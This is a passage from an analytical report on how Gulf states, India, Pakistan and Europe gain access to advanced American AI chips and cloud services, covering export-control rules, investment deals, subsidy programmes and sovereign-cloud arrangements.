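BIS estimated that the change would save about 50 licence applications a year, or 25 hours of paperwork and $950. This leaves out the benefit buyers care about, which is being able to order chips for a large data centre without worrying about whether they will get a licence. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that experts thought the change in chip access alone could be worth billions of dollars.

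Under the rule, government agencies and the eight American companies can also get certain military goods, satellites and industrial equipment without individual licences, subject to some conditions. G42 and Core42 can get only the chips and servers this way.

### G42's deadline

The authorisation for G42 and Core42 lasts 270 days. In the rule, BIS said the two companies would have to apply again if they failed to "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. BIS did not define the phrase, which could mean American majority ownership, a headquarters in the United States or both.

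The Wall Street Journal reported in July that G42 planned to become an American company with mostly American owners. In September, Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about selling a majority stake in G42 to American companies or setting up a new company in the United States, citing unnamed sources. G42 declined to comment. Two days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that G42 was also trying to raise billions of dollars from outside investors, according to AGBI's *AI giants Humain and G42 look to raise outside capital*.

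TNW takes the talks as a sign that the focus of American export controls has shifted from where chips go to who owns the company that holds them. There is considerable support for this view, since Washington already requires licences for Chinese-owned companies wherever they are, and the July rule applies similar reasoning to a friendly country. If permanent access requires American ownership, a country can keep the data centres and the jobs but loses the national company that was supposed to make it independent.

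TNW also argues that G42 received only temporary permission in return for each concession. That holds for G42, but TNW leaves out the government's own exemption, which has no end date. If the talks fail, Abu Dhabi could have a ministry buy chips and run them itself. G42 could also apply to stay on the list as a foreign company, or go back to ordinary licences. Chips that G42 has already installed would keep working after April. The deadline mainly threatens G42's very large expansion plans.

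American ownership would not settle the matter permanently either, because BIS can change its list and an American-owned G42 would have to obey US government orders, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

### MGX and the Trump family's crypto company

The rule's one sentence about MGX provides for favourable review of its applications to bring semiconductors and servers into the Emirates. Sheikh Tahnoun chairs MGX, which has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025 the company invested $2 billion in Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and paid with USD1, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family, issues USD1. The issuer of such a token holds the buyers' dollars and can earn interest on them. At 4%, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year.

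Investors connected to the Emirates paid half a billion dollars for almost half of World Liberty Financial four days before President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, according to a report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee. The report lists at least ten later decisions by the administration that benefited the Emirates, including the chip approvals and arms sales.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, called the July rule corrupt, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story. She said that Sheikh Tahnoun had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, that Trump had made $263 million in connection with the deal, and that the administration was now giving G42 licence-free chips and MGX special treatment despite reported fears that technology would leak to China. She wanted the Commerce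 Secretary and the head of BIS to explain the decision to Congress.

The White House has denied any conflict of interest. Helberg had answered a similar charge at the February hearing, before the rule existed. He said the accusation assumed that the Emirates had received technology they could not otherwise have had, which was untrue because the United States wants to export AI chips. CNBC also reported that nothing in the rule shows that the Emirati investments influenced it.

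Helberg's answer has some support. Saudi Arabia got its first approval in the same month as G42, for the same number of chips, and the Biden administration had already let Microsoft ship chips to the Emirates. The G42 clause would also be an odd thing to pay for, because it expires after nine months and puts pressure on the sheikh to give up control of his company. The sentence about MGX is harder to explain, because BIS gave detailed reasons for upgrading the country but none for singling out an investment firm that was not on the approved list. The lack of evidence in the rule proves little, since a motive of that kind would not be expected to appear in the Federal Register. No investigation has found improper conduct, and the suspicious timing alone does not show that money changed the policy.

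Whoever is right, a middle power faces the risk that a permission one American party regards as corrupt will be among the first things that party reviews when it returns to power.

### Saudi Arabia and HUMAIN

Saudi Arabia launched HUMAIN in May 2025, days before the Emirati campus was announced. The Public Investment Fund, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, owns it, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it. Its business includes data centres and Arabic language models.

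HUMAIN signed up several American partners at once. Nvidia agreed to supply 18,000 GB300 chips as the first part of a much larger order. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, agreed to a joint programme worth up to $10 billion, and Amazon to one of more than $5 billion. In November 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced a 500-megawatt data centre with HUMAIN. Dealing with two chip designers gives HUMAIN some bargaining power over price and delivery, but doesn't protect it from US export controls, which apply to both companies' chips.

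The Commerce Department approved HUMAIN's first large purchase in November 2025. Like G42, HUMAIN could buy up to 35,000 GB300-class chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. At 2,000 watts each, those chips would need about 70 megawatts. Semafor reports that HUMAIN is aiming for 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and 6 gigawatts by 2034, so the first approval covered less than 4% of the 2030 target.

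The July 2026 rule did not help Saudi buyers, whose suppliers still needed licences. One possible reason is that Saudi Arabia has kept warmer ties with Chinese firms than the Emirates have, as Semafor notes. If so, the Saudis are accepting less American access to keep a second source of supply, an option the Emirates gave up in 2024. The Saudi choice may prove wiser if relations with Washington sour.

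HUMAIN's chief executive told Semafor that its data centres, including those under construction, were sold out. The company has also considered listing its shares, though AGBI describes the plan as at an early stage. A share sale would bring in private money but could also add foreign shareholders to a company the state founded for national purposes.

### Qatar's 300,000 chips

Qatar was the last of the three to reach an agreement, and its agreement has the clearest chip numbers. On 23 November 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 may go to QAI, the national AI company that the Qatar Investment Authority set up in December 2025, and up to 200,000 to data centres that American companies operate in Qatar.

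The department did not publish the chip models, the names of the American operators or a delivery schedule, but rough estimates are possible. If the chips are no more powerful than those in a GB200 rack, 300,000 of them add up to about 12 billion TPP, fifteen times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed Qatar for 2025 to 2027. At 2,000 watts per chip, they would need 600 megawatts. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $38 million per megawatt, the data centres would cost about $23 billion to build and equip.

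QAI's third of this would draw 200 megawatts and cost roughly $7.6 billion. That is far more capacity than Qatar needs. If all of the country's roughly three million residents used AI agents as intensively as Meta's staff do, the most demanding case in the earlier table, they would need about 66,000 chips, and QAI would still have a third of its chips left over. In practice, most of its capacity will have to go to foreign customers, at least for the first few years.

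Qatar controls at most a third of the total, through QAI, which can decide what to run on its own chips and whom to serve. American terms on physical access, remote access and customer checks limit that control, and BIS will monitor compliance. If QAI wants to rent to Chinese-owned companies, the November rule on remote access also applies from a low threshold of 12 million TPP, which equals about 300 GB200-class chips, or 0.3% of QAI's share.

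Qatar only hosts the other 200,000 chips and cannot require the operators to put Qatari users first. Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026) describes these data centres as American-owned, but the department wrote only that American companies would operate them. Qatari funds might therefore own some of the buildings or chips, as G42 does in Abu Dhabi, and collect rent on them. This could be worth billions to Qatar, but the operators would still choose the users.

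All these numbers are upper limits. The United States has promised to authorise exports, but Nvidia or another company still has to deliver the chips, and Qatar still has to build data centres to house them. The agreement also does not provide for replacing the chips after 2028.

### What the three governments gave in return

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips authorised | No fixed limit for buyers on the July 2026 list; up to 500,000 a year in reports of the 2025 partnership | Up to 35,000 in HUMAIN's first approval, November 2025 | Up to 300,000 |
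| Share under national control | A fifth for G42, in the 2025 reports | All 35,000 | At most a third, through QAI |
| Investment promised | $1.4 trillion in the United States, including matching investment in American AI infrastructure | $600 billion, later raised to nearly $1 trillion | A partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, only part of it investment |
| Security terms | Removal of Huawei equipment, customer checks, monitoring open to American officials | Security and reporting requirements | Limits on physical and remote access, customer checks, BIS monitoring |
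| Expiry | 6 April 2027 for G42 and Core42; none for the government or the listed American firms | The term of each licence, normally four years | End of 2028 |

The investment row is the least reliable. The sums cover aircraft, energy and much else, and none is a price for chips. Qatar's $1.2 trillion partnership is worth more than five times the country's annual output of a little over $200 billion. Governments announce totals like these for effect, and usually include purchases and plans that already existed.

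The Emirates made a more specific promise to make "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) confirmed in July 2026. BIS did not publish the ratio, but if matching means dollar for dollar, a $30 billion data centre in Abu Dhabi commits the country to investing another $30 billion in the United States. The investor owns a share of whatever it pays for, and a fund like MGX, which has raised $49 billion for AI investments according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi's MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*, might well have bought American assets anyway. But the country loses flexibility, because it cannot use the same money to build things at home.

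The Emirates also gave military support. BIS attributed the July upgrade to the country's status as a Major Defense Partner and its help with American interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that Sheikh Tahnoun and other officials approached the White House directly after the war began. They pointed to India, which had won better trade treatment after becoming a major defence partner in 2016.

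It is hard to tell how much the war changed. The United States gave the Emirates the defence designation in 2024 and signed the AI framework in May 2025, and the licence-free access implemented part of that framework. The war probably sped up the decision, and it may explain why the upgrade also covered military goods. Varghese reports in *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* that an Emirati minister of state, Saeed Al Hajeri, credited the country's own export controls and compliance. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, doubted that military help was relevant at all, since being a good wartime partner does not show that a country can keep a data centre secure.

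That objection is sound on security, but the rule was also a reward that Washington wanted other governments to notice. The support exposed the Emirates to attack. Iranian strikes damaged two of Amazon's data centres there in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target.

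## Trading a large market for investment: India and its neighbours

The Gulf governments obtained American chips by offering investment, energy and security concessions. India has less public money for AI but hundreds of millions of potential customers, and American companies are offering to invest. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have promised tens of billions of dollars for data centres there, while the Indian government's AI programme has a budget of about $1.1 billion over five years. Most Indian buyers need no American licence for chips, so India has not had to bargain for permission as the United Arab Emirates did.

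### What India offers foreign companies

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2026 that 100 million people in India used ChatGPT every week, more than in any country except the United States. Anthropic also ranks India second for use of its Claude models. Many of the users are programmers. *Democratising AI in India* (2026), a paper from the Indian government's press office, PIB, puts the country's technology and AI workforce at more than 6 million.

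The rating agency Crisil estimates that data centres also cost about a fifth less to develop in India than in several competing Asia-Pacific markets, and that rents are 30–35% lower (Prokerala, *India's data centre capacity set for 5-fold surge by 2030*, 2026).

The national budget of February 2026 added a tax holiday. Until 2047, a foreign company that uses Indian data centres to sell cloud services to customers abroad will pay no Indian tax on that income. It must serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller, which does pay tax. If a related company owns the data centre, the tax authority will accept a reported profit from that company of 15% on its costs. For example, a subsidiary that spends $1 billion a year running a data centre for its American parent would report a profit of $150 million and owe about $38 million at a tax rate of 25%. The parent's profits from foreign customers,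 which could be much larger, would not be taxed in India.

Indian states also compete for these projects. A minister in Karnataka, a rival of Andhra Pradesh, estimated that Andhra Pradesh's concessions to Google on land, water, power and tax were worth ₹22,000 crore (₹220 billion). That is about $2.3 billion at 95 rupees to the dollar, or 15% of Google's promised investment, though a rival's estimate may well be high.

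### What companies have announced and what they have built

| Project | Money promised | Planned power | Owner | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Visakhapatnam (Andhra Pradesh) | $15 billion, 2026–2030 | 1 gigawatt | Google, with the Indian firms AdaniConneX and Airtel as partners | Under construction since April 2026; first phase due in 2028 |
| Microsoft, several cities | $17.5 billion, 2026–2029, on top of an earlier $3 billion | No figure announced | Microsoft | Older sites in service; target for a new Hyderabad cluster was mid-2026 |
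| Amazon, Maharashtra and Telangana | $8.3 billion and $7 billion | No figure announced | Amazon | Older sites in service; expansion planned over many years |
| HyperVault, Hyderabad | Up to $7.4 billion | Up to 1 gigawatt | Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) and partners | Land secured in September 2026 |
| OpenAI, as a HyperVault tenant | Not announced | 100 megawatts at first, possibly 1 gigawatt | HyperVault owns the site | Agreement announced in February 2026 |

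The sums in the table cover different things. A fully equipped gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs about $38 billion on Epoch AI's figures, so Google's $15 billion would pay for only about 400 megawatts of typical capacity. Either Google plans to spend more later or it has left some of the chips out of the total. HyperVault's $7.4 billion, reported in The Express Tribune's *India's TCS unit to invest up to $7.4 billion* (2026), is about a fifth of the typical cost, roughly enough for land, buildings, power and cooling. Its tenants would have to supply the chips, and TCS, India's largest software-services company, would mainly be their landlord.

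HyperVault also has no fixed timetable. The Pioneer's *TCS's HyperVault to build Rs 70,000 Cr AI data centre in Hyderabad* (2026) reported that TCS would build in phases as customers ask for capacity. TCS said it intends to serve frontier AI companies and large cloud providers, but did not say whether OpenAI's first 100 megawatts would be at this site.

Google's project is much further along. A Google executive said in August that the first phase would take 24 to 30 months and the whole hub about five years (Deshmukh 2026, *Google、ヴィシャーカーパトナムに1GWのAIハブ*, a Japanese summary of an interview with an Indian newspaper). The state's chief minister has promised to open the centre on 15 August 2028, India's Independence Day (Aruna 2026, *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028*). New undersea cables will link it to Singapore, Australia, West Asia and Europe. The cables and the tax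 holiday suggest that much of the computing will serve people outside India.

People living near the site have objected, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Google's $15bn India data centre is running into water and wildlife*, described protests and court challenges over water use and a neighbouring wildlife sanctuary. In The New Indian Express' *Power, water, jobs* (2026), Google said it had chosen air cooling because its own study found pressure on local water supplies. It also promised to pay for the upgrades needed to the power network. Air cooling deals with the water problem but usually uses more electricity, and Google does not publish the power needs of individual sites. Activists want Andhra Pradesh to stop approving data centres until there is better evidence of their effects.

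Most of India's planned data-centre capacity has yet to be built. The property consultancy Knight Frank counted 1.6 gigawatts in service in June 2026, for all kinds of computing, and 0.32 gigawatts under construction. Another 8.33 gigawatts were planned, nearly two-thirds of it at an early stage, according to Prokerala's *India's data centre pipeline reaches 8.33 GW driven by AI adoption* (2026). Google's hub alone is three times as large as the total under construction, so the count apparently leaves out sites where crews are still clearing land.

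The consultancy JLL expects India to have 6 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2029. Prokerala's *India's data centre capacity expected to jump to 6 GW by 2029* (2026) reported that developers completed 85 megawatts in the first half of 2026. They would have to build about seven times as fast to meet the forecast. Companies have signed contracts for much of the new space, so demand is real. But projects of this size depend on power connections and permits, and the capacity may well arrive several years late.

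### Free subscriptions and business partnerships

Indians mostly use foreign AI through apps, at prices well below American ones. In August 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go, a cheaper subscription, in India at ₹399 (about $4) a month. From 4 November 2025, it gave new subscribers a year free. The search company Perplexity had already offered a free year of its paid service to about 360 million customers of the phone company Airtel, and Google offered 18 free months of its paid Gemini plan through Airtel's rival Jio.

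These offers help the companies sign up users before their competitors do. The first free years of ChatGPT Go ran out in November 2026. Professional users have already noticed less generous terms. Sheetal Lalwani, a co-founder of the Indian payments company Juspay, said in October that the usage included in AI subscriptions had fallen to a fifth of its peak, according to Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026).

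Anthropic has concentrated on businesses. It opened an office in Bengaluru in February 2026 and formed a partnership with Infosys, one of India's largest software-services companies, to build AI agents for telecoms, banks and manufacturers. Two weeks earlier, an index of Indian technology shares had fallen about 6% in a day after Anthropic released tools that investors thought could replace some of the work these companies sell. The partnership lets Infosys resell the technology that threatens its business, which is probably better for it than leaving those sales to a competitor.

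### The IndiaAI Mission

The public side of India's effort is the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024. The government invites private companies to offer chips at a fixed hourly price, approves the users and pays part of the bill, rather than buying most of the chips itself. Suppliers include Jio, Tata Communications and Yotta. By March 2026, suppliers had offered 38,231 chips, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026).

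The government usually quotes a price of ₹65 (about $0.70) per chip per hour, an average across strong and weak chips. The lowest bids averaged about ₹115, and the state pays up to 40%, so the user pays as little as ₹69. Chips suitable for training large models cost more. The blog veda.ng, which compared the official price lists, gives ₹153 for an Nvidia H100 and ₹323 for the newer B200. With the full 40% subsidy, a user would pay about ₹92 and ₹194.

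These prices are still low enough to be useful to a ministry. Renting 144 B200s for a year, enough for the advice service described earlier, would cost about $4.3 million, or $2.6 million after the subsidy. The subsidised cost is slightly less than the estimated $3 million a year for building and running the service, and the ministry would not need to build anything.

Of the 190 projects approved by March, 78 belonged to government bodies, 76 to start-ups and small firms, and 36 to universities, researchers and students. By August there were 237 approved projects, with 9.3 million chip-hours between them, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The full pool of chips could supply that many hours in about ten days.

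Companies building Indian models get much more. *India AI Mission* (2026), by the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, found that over 85% of the roughly ₹1,100 crore ($116 million) in computing subsidies had gone to projects building Indian models. Takshashila describes this money as disbursed, but most of it must still have been only promised, since IndiaAI had received just ₹401 crore for all purposes by 9 February 2026, less than 4% of the programme's five-year budget. The government had also cut the 2025–26 allocation from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore.

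The best-known recipient is Sarvam AI, a start-up that has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion weights. According to press reports, it received 4,096 H100s for six months, with a subsidy of ₹99 crore towards a bill of ₹247 crore ($26 million). Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the government may take a stake of 1–2% in return. Even running constantly at full speed, those chips would have done about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the 10²⁶ threshold for a frontier developer. Sarvam's larger model is less than a twentieth of the size of Kimi K3. The money buys Indian-language models and engineers who know how to train them, but it will not produce a competitor to OpenAI.

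### Idle chips and a chip shortage

Most of the subsidised chips were idle in early 2026. Of the 33,099 chips suppliers had committed, IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 to users and 7,418 were in use, according to Economic Times figures that veda.ng quotes. telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) attributes this to slow installation, slow approval and users' lack of money. In October a senior official still complained of weak demand, but that month Juspay and several start-ups told Business Standard that they were waiting three to six months for chips.

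Both accounts can be true. An official has to approve each subsidised project, while a growing company wants to buy particular chips immediately and run whatever it likes on them, so the paperwork is probably a bigger obstacle than the price.

Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported that the government plans to buy five years of computing time on its next 10,000 chips from suppliers in advance and distribute it to users. The government will also probably let suppliers rent chips to foreign customers at commercial prices. Buying in advance should attract suppliers, but it leaves taxpayers with the cost of any chips that stay idle.

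In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026), the physicist Nishant Sahdev argues that the programme supports the wrong thing. He says computing gets cheaper without public help, while India's real advantage is speech and text in its many languages, which no foreign company will collect for India's benefit. His point about data is good, but his point about prices looks weaker after a year in which Indian firms have queued for chips. Even with better data, someone would still need chips to train on it.

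### Public and foreign computing power

| | Approximate number of chips | Power, at 2,000 watts per chip | Who decides on its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government system ordered for a Delhi data centre | 1,100, if its stated speed is for 16-bit operations | 2 megawatts | The government |
| IndiaAI pool | 38,231 | 76 megawatts | Indian companies own the chips; the government approves subsidised users |
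| IndiaAI chips in use, early 2026 | 7,418 | 15 megawatts | The approved users |
| Google's hub, when complete | 500,000 | 1,000 megawatts | Google |

Google's hub would therefore hold about thirteen times as many chips as the whole IndiaAI pool, and its chips would be newer. The gap matters less for ordinary public services, since the pool could run more than a hundred services like the one for a million citizens. It would matter more if officials used AI agents heavily. At the earlier estimate of about 2,200 chips per 100,000 officials, India's roughly three million central government employees would need about 65,000 newer chips. The government would then have to rent chips from Google, Microsoft or Amazon, or pay Indian companies to buy many more.

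### What the summit and the trade talks changed

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 February 2026, the first of the global AI summits to take place in a developing country. A working group led by India, Egypt and Kenya wanted governments to treat computing power and other AI resources as global public goods. The closing declaration, which the United States and China both endorsed, supported wider access, but it was voluntary and no country received chips under it. Frontier labs promised to share statistics on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages.

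The agreements made around the summit did more for access. OpenAI announced its deal with Tata, the conglomerate that owns TCS, and India joined Pax Silica. Indian business groups also pledged large sums, including $110 billion over seven years from Reliance, Jio's parent company. If Reliance spent even a quarter of that on computing, Indian companies would own far more computing capacity than the IndiaAI Mission can pay for.

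India and the United States had published a framework for a trade agreement earlier that month. Under it, the United States would cut its tariff on Indian goods to 18%, and India said it intended to buy $500 billion of American products over five years. Both governments promised to increase trade in AI chips and other data-centre equipment. The Supreme Court struck down the legal basis for the American tariffs two weeks later, but the promise on technology did not depend on the tariffs.

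The trade framework mostly confirmed the access to chips that India already had. The withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule in 2025 had made a bigger difference, because under the rule's cap the IndiaAI pool alone could have used up to three-quarters of India's basic allowance for 2025 to 2027. Neither the framework nor Pax Silica guarantees that this access will last, as Singapore discovered in November 2026.

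### Does the value go abroad?

Critics of India's approach say the country is once again exporting raw material and importing the finished product. Indian users supply conversations in dozens of languages, and OpenAI uses conversations from consumer accounts to improve its models unless the user opts out. American companies own the models and most of the planned chips, and they will pay little tax on foreign sales. India supplies land, electricity and water for data centres that employ few people once they are built. PIB says that India hosts nearly 20% of the world's data but has 3% of data-centre capacity. That much data could hardly fit in 3% of the world's data centres, so the first figure more likely describes data that Indians produce, which would support the critics' argument.

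The counterargument is that the gains from using AI are much larger than the gains from owning it. If 25 million Indians each have a free subscription that is worth ₹399 a month to them, the benefit is about $1.3 billion a year, more than the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget, and it costs the Indian state nothing. A student who uses AI as a good tutor, or a shopkeeper who uses it as a free accountant, benefits regardless of who owns the model. Foreign investment also pays for power lines and cables that India would otherwise have to finance itself.

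But when the free period ends, the same $1.3 billion becomes a yearly payment to foreign companies. Users will still gain if the service is worth more to them than its price, and competition has so far kept prices low. Three American companies were giving away subscriptions at the same time, and anyone can run Chinese open-weight models. The reply is therefore convincing for consumers and small businesses, at least while they can switch easily.

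The argument is less convincing for the software-services industry, which earns more than $200 billion a year from exports. If AI lets Infosys do a job with half the staff, it gains only if it can keep some of the savings. Its foreign clients will want lower prices, and the lab that supplies the model can charge more. India's engineers would then be more productive, but India would earn less from their work. This seems a more serious risk than the loss of data, and cheap subscriptions do nothing to reduce it.

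In return for giving up twenty years of tax, India could ask for a reserved share of the computing power, as Qatar did for its national company. This would be much easier to negotiate before the buildings are finished.

### Pakistan and the smaller neighbours

Pakistan has about 250 million people but few of India's advantages in these negotiations. Like Kuwait, it is in group D:4, so American sellers need a licence to send it advanced chips. Its technology industry is far smaller than India's, and it has had repeated financial crises. China is its closest military partner and supplies most of its imported weapons. That makes American officials more cautious about chip exports, but also gives Pakistan easier access to Chinese models and hardware.

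Pakistan's government has tried to attract investment with electricity. The country's power plants can produce more than customers pay for, and in May 2025 the government set aside 2,000 megawatts for bitcoin mining and AI data centres. By Epoch AI's figure for typical costs, filling that much capacity with AI equipment would cost $76 billion. In February 2026 Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif promised to invest $1 billion in AI by 2030. Spending all of it on data centres would buy about 26 megawatts of capacity, or 13,000 chips. That would be plenty for public services, so Pakistan's main problem is getting permission to buy the chips, not paying for them.

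Pakistan's relations with Washington have improved quickly, mostly over matters other than AI. Pakistan won a lower American tariff in July 2025 and signed agreements on minerals. In January 2026 it agreed with an affiliate of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company, to explore using the USD1 token for international payments. The Emirates' dealings with the same company came before the United States relaxed its chip rules for them, but Pakistan remained in D:4. Pakistani officials may hope that minerals and goodwill will eventually make BIS more willing to approve chip exports. They would also have to show that Chinese companies could not use the chips, which is difficult in a country where China Mobile owns one of the main phone networks, Zong.

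For most people in the smaller South Asian countries, access to American AI means a subscription. OpenAI extended ChatGPT Go to Pakistan, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka, Nepal and twelve other Asian countries in October 2025. Pakistanis could pay in rupees, while Bangladeshis and Sri Lankans had to pay about $5 a month in dollars.

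## Buying AI through foreign clouds and joint ventures: Europe

European governments and large firms mostly rent American models through cloud companies, under contracts that set out where their data goes and who can see it. They need these terms because they handle confidential records. A German tax office, for example, cannot put taxpayers' files into a consumer app. Most European buyers don't need an American licence for chips, so they worry less about getting AI than about who controls it once they have it.

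### From a ministry to an American model

A German ministry that wants an OpenAI model to summarise case files can sign a contract with Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, and choose a data-centre region such as Frankfurt. The ministry's software then sends each file over an encrypted connection to servers that hold a copy of the model. The servers decrypt the file, run the model and return an encrypted summary, and Microsoft charges by the token. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic's Claude models in much the same way. The lab that developed the model does not normally see the files, but the cloud company may keep requests for some weeks to check for abuse unless the customer negotiates an exemption.

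Data sent to a cloud provider's Frankfurt region may be processed elsewhere. Cloud companies often offer their newest models first under plans that send each request to whichever data centre has spare chips, sometimes outside Europe. A ministry that requires processing in one country may have to wait for a model or pay more. It also gets no access to models that a lab withholds from general sale, such as Anthropic's Mythos.

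### What a sovereign cloud changes

A sovereign cloud is a cloud service whose operator promises to limit what foreign companies and governments can do with it. The label has no agreed legal meaning in Europe. EU governments have argued for years about a common certificate, because France wanted the top grade to exclude suppliers subject to foreign law, while the Netherlands, Ireland and others feared losing American suppliers.

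Moving the servers to Europe is the easiest change. It puts them under European courts and regulators, but does not affect orders addressed to the company that owns them.

Restricting the staff gives more protection, because an administrator can read or copy data. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg in January 2026. German subsidiaries run it and only EU residents operate it, so an engineer in Seattle cannot simply log in. But Amazon still owns the subsidiaries and can give them instructions.

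The customer can also hold the encryption keys, so that a cloud company ordered to turn over stored files can provide only encrypted data. This works very well for backups but much less well for AI, because a model has to process requests unencrypted, which puts the text in the memory of the provider's machine. Newer chips support confidential computing, which keeps that memory encrypted and proves to the customer which software is running. The customer then has to trust the chip designers instead of the cloud operator, and the main designers (Nvidia, Intel and AMD) are also American.

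Control over updates is the hardest thing to move to Europe. Whoever writes an update can make the software copy data or stop working. Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, runs Microsoft's cloud software for German public bodies. Microsoft writes the updates, and Delos checks and installs them. Nobody can read every line of a large update, so the checks will mainly catch crude tampering. Delos can refuse an update, but not for long, because servers without security fixes soon become unsafe.

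| | Ordinary American cloud, European region | Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud | Delos Cloud | European provider with its own software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | Europe, though some requests may leave | Germany | Germany | Europe |
| Who operates them | Amazon, Google or Microsoft staff, in many countries | EU residents employed by Amazon subsidiaries | An SAP subsidiary | The provider |
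| Who writes the updates | The American company | Amazon | Microsoft | The provider, often from open-source code |
| American parent company | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Effect of an American order to stop service | Immediate | Uncertain; Amazon designed it to run cut off from its other regions | Runs on without new updates | None on the cloud itself; new chips could become harder to buy |

### Why American law still reaches the supplier

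In 2013 American prosecutors wanted emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, and Microsoft argued that an American warrant had no force there. The case had reached the Supreme Court when Congress settled it in 2018 by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act (CLOUD Act). The act requires providers subject to American jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored.

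Under the Act, prosecutors need a judge's warrant to get the content of files or emails. The provider can ask the court to cancel the warrant, but a court can also forbid the provider to tell the customer about it. EU data protection law generally bars a company from obeying such a warrant without an international agreement, so a provider may have to break one law to obey the other. Britain has such an agreement with the United States, and the EU began negotiating its own in 2019.

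Because the legal test is control, a European subsidiary gives limited protection. If Amazon can order its German subsidiary to retrieve a file, an American court can order Amazon to get it. Even SAP might be within reach of American courts, since it has a large American business and its shares trade in New York.

On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing. Asked by a senator whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American government without French approval, he said he could not, but added that it had never happened. Microsoft's critics cite his inability to give the guarantee, which was already clear from US law, while its defenders cite the absence of past transfers. That absence is evidence that such orders are rare, but it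 is weaker evidence about what a more confrontational administration would do.

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. American companies may not provide services to people under such sanctions. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft acknowledged the "disconnection" of a sanctioned official but said it had never stopped serving the court. Its statement did not make clear whether Microsoft or the court's staff closed the account. Later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company the German government owns.

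Encryption keys would not have helped Khan, because no one had asked Microsoft for his data. The danger was an order to stop serving a customer, and export controls can cut off far more customers at once. When Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models in June 2026, its European customers lost them too, including any who had paid to keep their requests in Europe. Microsoft has promised to fight in court any order to suspend its European services, and to keep a backup of its code in Switzerland for European partners. These promises offer some protection, but Microsoft would have to obey the order if it lost in court.

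### Norway: a British landlord and American tenants

OpenAI announced Stargate Norway in July 2025 as its first European data-centre project. It planned to be an early customer of the 230-megawatt site near Narvik, in the far north, which was due to have 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Nscale, a British company that builds data centres and rents out AI chips, and the Norwegian industrial group Aker would each own half of the site.

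Most of that changed within a year. OpenAI wanted about half the capacity at Stargate Norway but never closed the deal, and Microsoft took it instead, according to Quartz (2026). Nscale (2026) announced in April that Microsoft would rent more than 30,000 additional chips there in 2027 and that Nscale would manage the project alone. Microsoft had already committed $6.2 billion to the site, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* reports that OpenAI will now rent computing power there through Microsoft because that costs less. This may explain why Fenstad's *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (2026) still named OpenAI as the customer in September.

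The site is behind schedule. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026) found no building in operation in satellite images from 5 July, although it expected 92 megawatts by the end of the year. Fenstad reported that the contractor's three buildings, totalling 100 megawatts, would be finished in 2027. *Nvidia's Grip on Nordic AI* (Teige, 2026) reported that on 23 November one of Nvidia's partners in northern Norway was still preparing to install its chips.

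Hydropower in Narvik costs 4 to 5 cents a unit, against up to 10 cents for power elsewhere in Europe, so the commercial case for the project is good. The benefit to Norwegian users is less clear. Nscale (2026) announced in May that Norway's export credit agency, Eksfin, had joined four banks in committing $790 million to the project. The Norwegian state therefore shares the lending risk on a data centre whose capacity Microsoft will control.

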